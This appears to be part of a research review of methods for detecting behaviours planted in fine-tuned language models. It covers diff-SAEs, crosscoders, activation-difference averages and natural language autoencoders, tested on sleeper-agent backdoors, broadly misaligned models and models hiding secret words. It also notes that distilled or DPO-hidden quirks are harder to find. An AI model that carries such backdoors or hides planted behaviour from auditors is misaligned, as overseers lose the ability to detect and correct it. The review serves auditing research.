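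A high score also doesn't show that the latent represents the backdoor. Only the trigger prompts contain "2024", so a latent for that number would get a perfect score. A second model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with safe code for both years, would help rule this out. In the clean-model control for staged fine-tuning, most of the relevant latents responded only to single tokens from the sleeper-agent data.

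To pick the best of up to 30,720 latents, Kumar had to know which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't know. Kumar also didn't use steering to test whether the chosen latent affects the code. The study shows that a diff-SAE can contain a latent that separates trigger prompts from the rest, but not that anyone could find this latent without already knowing the trigger.

Kumar suggests that fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector to the activation whenever the trigger appears. If so, a dictionary may be unnecessary, because Δ would be close to this vector on trigger prompts and much smaller elsewhere, and principal component analysis should also find the vector. The study doesn't compare the dictionary with principal component analysis.

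### Why the crosscoder did worse than chance

A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would be active on about 25 of the 500 trigger prompts, giving it a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of 0.076. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01, which is far worse than random, though Kumar describes it as barely better than random. Because this was the highest score among 30,720 latents, it should have been above 0.076 by chance alone.

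After LoRA, this latent seems to have responded mostly to prompts with no year. Its precision at layer 18 was 0.024, as three of the 125 prompts it was active on contained the trigger. The other 122 were harmless, yet the reported false positive rate is only 0.003. These numbers are consistent if the rate counts only the 1,000 prompts from 2023. The latent would then have been active on about three of those prompts, and the remaining 119 or so would have had no year. The crosscoder's figures for layer 26 are also consistent under this reading.

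After full fine-tuning, no crosscoder latent at layers 14, 18 or 22 was active on any trigger prompt. A working crosscoder should have latents that respond to ordinary features of the text. For example, a latent for the words "Current Year" would be active on about 42 trigger prompts and 83 prompts from 2023, and would score about 0.12.

Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor has to compete with everything else a crosscoder represents. That could explain why no latent isolates the trigger, but latents for everything else would still fire on many trigger prompts. More likely, the crosscoder was badly trained or the scoring went wrong. The crosscoder was trained on 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, so it had fewer than 1,000 steps to learn to reconstruct two full activations.

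The L1 penalty may have hurt the crosscoder's performance, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a diff-SAE compares with a well-trained crosscoder. Even this crosscoder reached 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, where its best latent was active on 125 prompts, 77 of which contained the trigger.

### A crosscoder that also learns the difference

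*Delta-Crosscoder* offers a stronger test of crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning. The method uses BatchTopK and adds a term to the crosscoder's loss:

‖Δ − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖²

Here dᵢ and dᵢ′ are latent i's directions for the base and fine-tuned models. The sum covers only 80% of the latents. The other 20% are reserved for features the models share. This smaller group is allowed more active latents and helps to reconstruct both activations, but it can't contribute to the reconstruction of Δ. The researchers gave the new term a weight of 0.005 because larger weights harmed the reconstruction of the activations themselves.

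The added term is close to the one that a diff-SAE researcher proposed after comparing the two kinds of dictionary on Gemma.

The training text also brings out differences between the models. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens, alongside web text, conversations and, by default, the fine-tuning data. In two settings, the researchers left out the fine-tuning data and report still finding latents with the same effects.

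They tested the method on ten models:

| Planted behaviour | Starting model | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about baking cakes or a Kansas abortion vote | Llama | 2 |
| Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| Broad misalignment, from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 |
| A liking for cats, learned from sequences of numbers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 |

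The test for each model used the three non-shared latents with the most extreme ratio between their two decoder lengths. It involved steering with each latent and reading the text that activated it most strongly. A method succeeded on a model if at least one latent passed both checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with k = 400, but for k = 200 the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

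Some successes were clearer than others. Adding the baking latent's direction to the original model made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The "gold" latents never made the model output the word "gold", but one of them fired on riddles about precious metals and wedding rings. With the cat latent, the original model expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The researchers judged these results knowing each planted behaviour, which makes it easier to mistake a weak effect for a success.

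The paper reports a method-level false positive rate of 0%, but it counts a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model, which is normally called a miss. A better test of false positives compared two identical copies of Llama. The relative length of each latent's two directions, which is 0.5 when the two are equally long, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the other checks. However, Δ is exactly zero for identical models, so comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder and more informative test.

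The lengths may also separate real changes from noise less clearly than the paper implies. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage. One of its directions would then be only about 11% longer than the other. Most of the difference between the models would have to be in the angle between the two directions, which the ranking does not use.

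The researchers didn't compare Delta-Crosscoder with a diff-SAE, although a diff-SAE trains directly on the quantity they added to the loss. They also report no experiment that removes only the new loss term, so the ten successes could be due as much to the training text or the reserved latents as to that term.

None of the studies in this section compares staged fine-tuning with a diff-SAE on the same model. A fair comparison would use the same layer, text and amount of compute for both methods, steer with an equal number of candidates from each, and count how many change the planted behaviour.

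### Averaging the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens, which works with the average of Δ and uses no dictionary. Minder and colleagues introduce the lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and average Δ at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and its topic has barely emerged by the fifth token.

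The researchers interpret these averages with several tools. With the logit lens, they feed an average directly into the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens. With Patchscope, they insert the average into a prompt where the model has been repeating words, and record the word it produces next. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the average to its activations while it answers everyday requests.

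In a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk for higher returns.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: 20 with false beliefs, six with broad misalignment, six trained to hide a word and one trained to love cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. A separate language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 means roughly that the agent identified the general subject. Each query in the table sends one prompt to both the original and fine-tuned models:

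| What the agent received | Maximum queries | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences, interpreted | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Average differences, interpreted | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent could therefore learn more from the averages alone than from 50 conversations with the models. The exception was the word-hiding game, where the models' replies plainly showed what they had learned and the agent did very well without the averages.

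Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false beliefs and misalignment. Both got perfect scores on the word game, and the lens did better on the cat model. The comparison is rough, because *Delta-Crosscoder* took the lens's scores from the earlier paper and gave its own grader material only for a latent that had already been recovered. Still, the dictionary showed no clear advantage in identifying the subject of narrow fine-tuning.

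### Why narrow training leaves such a clear trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the input. A diff-SAE can put this constant shift in its decoder bias, where none of the latents would reveal it.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed the shift while the fine-tuned model was running. At each token, they swapped the part of its activation along the average difference for the base model's part and left the rest unchanged. Prediction loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, loss fell in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the shift had been worsening their predictions there. In Gemma 3 1B, loss on web text rose slightly, but by no more than when the researchers replaced the activation along unrelated directions.

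If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers tested this by adding web text to 40,000 documents about a false belief. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged above 2. But the models, particularly Llama, also absorbed the false belief less fully, so part of the reduction may come from a weaker planted behaviour.

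Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and it didn't hide the traces of narrow training. When the researchers compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so that Δ also included all the chat training, the agent identified the planted belief about as well as before. The success of simple averages on planted behaviours therefore doesn't show that they could replace a dictionary for studying chat training.

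The 33 models also include no sleeper agents. If a change occurs only when a trigger is present, an average over ordinary text would contain little of it, although the subject of the backdoor might still show up in the average.

### How researchers make a test model changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether planted behaviours are easy to find because of how researchers plant them. The behaviours were three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They taught each quirk to small OLMo and Gemma models in seven ways, producing 61 models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it at similar rates, because a stronger quirk might be easier to detect.

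In the most realistic version, the researchers hid the quirk in the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a normal stage of chat training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs related to the quirk. In the other versions, the researchers added the quirk after chat training, as most studies do.

They also made 96 models by distillation, training each student model on replies written by a teacher that already had the quirk. The teacher and student came from different model families to avoid the kind of hidden transfer that produced the cat-loving model.

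One of their detection tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors. When the oracle received Δ, an investigator model identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in students of such models. The rate was 10.8% for the version that hid the quirk in normal chat training, and 6.0% for students whose teachers had learned the quirk through DPO after chat training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural writing in the usual fine-tuning data may leave a signature, which students avoid by learning from a teacher's normal replies.

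The choice of training data also had a large effect. The researchers trained a second set of submarine models on newly generated data, and these showed the quirk about as often as the first set but were generally harder to interpret. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, although they tested this only on the baking quirk.

Mixing in unrelated data gave less consistent results than it had for Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Importantly, Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's strength roughly constant, whereas the false beliefs weakened in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Szablewski and colleagues also averaged Δ over chat data rather than the opening tokens of web text.

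A score from one planted behaviour may therefore depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Kumar's fine-tuning data was all database code, and the ten models in *Delta-Crosscoder* were all narrowly fine-tuned, so both studies probably tested easy cases. Kumar's result would be more convincing if a diff-SAE also isolated the trigger in a model that had learned the same rule by distillation, or from a varied dataset in which only a small part taught the rule.

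### One unchanged SAE for both models

An auditor who already has an SAE for the original model can diff the models with that SAE alone, without further training, rather than use it as an extra check on staged fine-tuning.

This approach worked well in its best-known use, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, they compared SAE activations on a dataset before and after fine-tuning, then searched the roughly 1,000 latents that had changed most. They found directions that control the misalignment and that exist in the original model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. An unchanged SAE can detect this kind of change.

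Other results have been less encouraging. When Dumas's team used a base-model SAE to look for what chat training had added to Gemma, the latents they identified were not interpretable. Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from SAEs on their planted quirks and left the SAEs out of their main results. The two cases don't share one obvious explanation, since chat training changes a model far more than training on bad advice does, while the quirks were narrow but planted in much smaller models than OpenAI's.

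*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* shows how much an unchanged SAE's latent activations can shift even after a short fine-tuning run. The study fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on one task at a time, with 2,000 examples for each of the three larger tasks. After training on logical inference, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the cosine similarity between the old and new latent activations was only 0.557.

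The paper interprets this contrast as a hidden change in the model's concepts, but some of it may come from how the two cosines work. Suppose a constant vector shared by every activation accounts for four fifths of an activation's squared length. If this vector stays the same and the overall cosine is 0.96, the remaining component has a cosine of (0.96 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.8. An SAE can subtract the constant vector before encoding, so its latents respond to the component that changed more. Some small changes also push latents across their thresholds, switching them on or off. Adding random noise of the same size as Δ to the original activations would show how far the latent cosine falls without any fine-tuning.

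The same study supports trying principal component analysis first. The first component accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in Δ at layer 7, depending on the task, but at most 33% at layer 22. A dictionary therefore has more to add in later layers, at least in this model. But the study planted no behaviour, so it can't show whether either method finds the changes that matter.

### Describing the difference in plain language

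A dictionary produces a list of latents that someone still has to interpret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to get a written description directly from Δ. They used existing natural language autoencoders, in which one language model writes a description of an activation vector and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The two models are trained together, with a reward that depends on how closely the direction of the reconstruction matches that of the original.

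The researchers had trained these autoencoders only on single activations, so they first checked whether the autoencoders could describe combinations of activations. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they computed the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and had the autoencoders describe the result. With activations taken at the word itself, the descriptions included the correct fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

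They then described Δ for models trained to hide a secret word, with 20 words for each of four starting models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. The clearest signals usually came from tokens before the user's message, such as the system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". A model processes these tokens before any question, so Δ at these tokens is the same for every conversation. An auditor could therefore sometimes find the secret word without thinking of a suitable question or having the model write anything.

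As a control, the researchers counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of the other models. Most words appeared much less often there, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared in descriptions of all the models, so finding either word is weak evidence about a particular model.

On three Qwen models with broad misalignment, the method did better than questioning the models but worse than the average difference. These are mean grades from the same kind of 1-to-5 evaluation that Minder and colleagues used:

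| Fine-tuning data | Average difference | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The descriptions tended to open with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mention its subject only in passing. The agent reading them often took the format to be the main change. Because the autoencoder rescales every vector to the same length, its descriptions don't show how large a change is. A tiny difference left by harmless fine-tuning could produce a description worded as confidently as one for a major change.

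Blasi Núñez and colleagues also continued training two of the autoencoders on a mixture of activation differences and analogies, with a bonus for naming the correct word. They trained on six secret words and tested on models with seven others. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of descriptions that named the model's own secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the autoencoder still missed secrets that the original version had almost never found.
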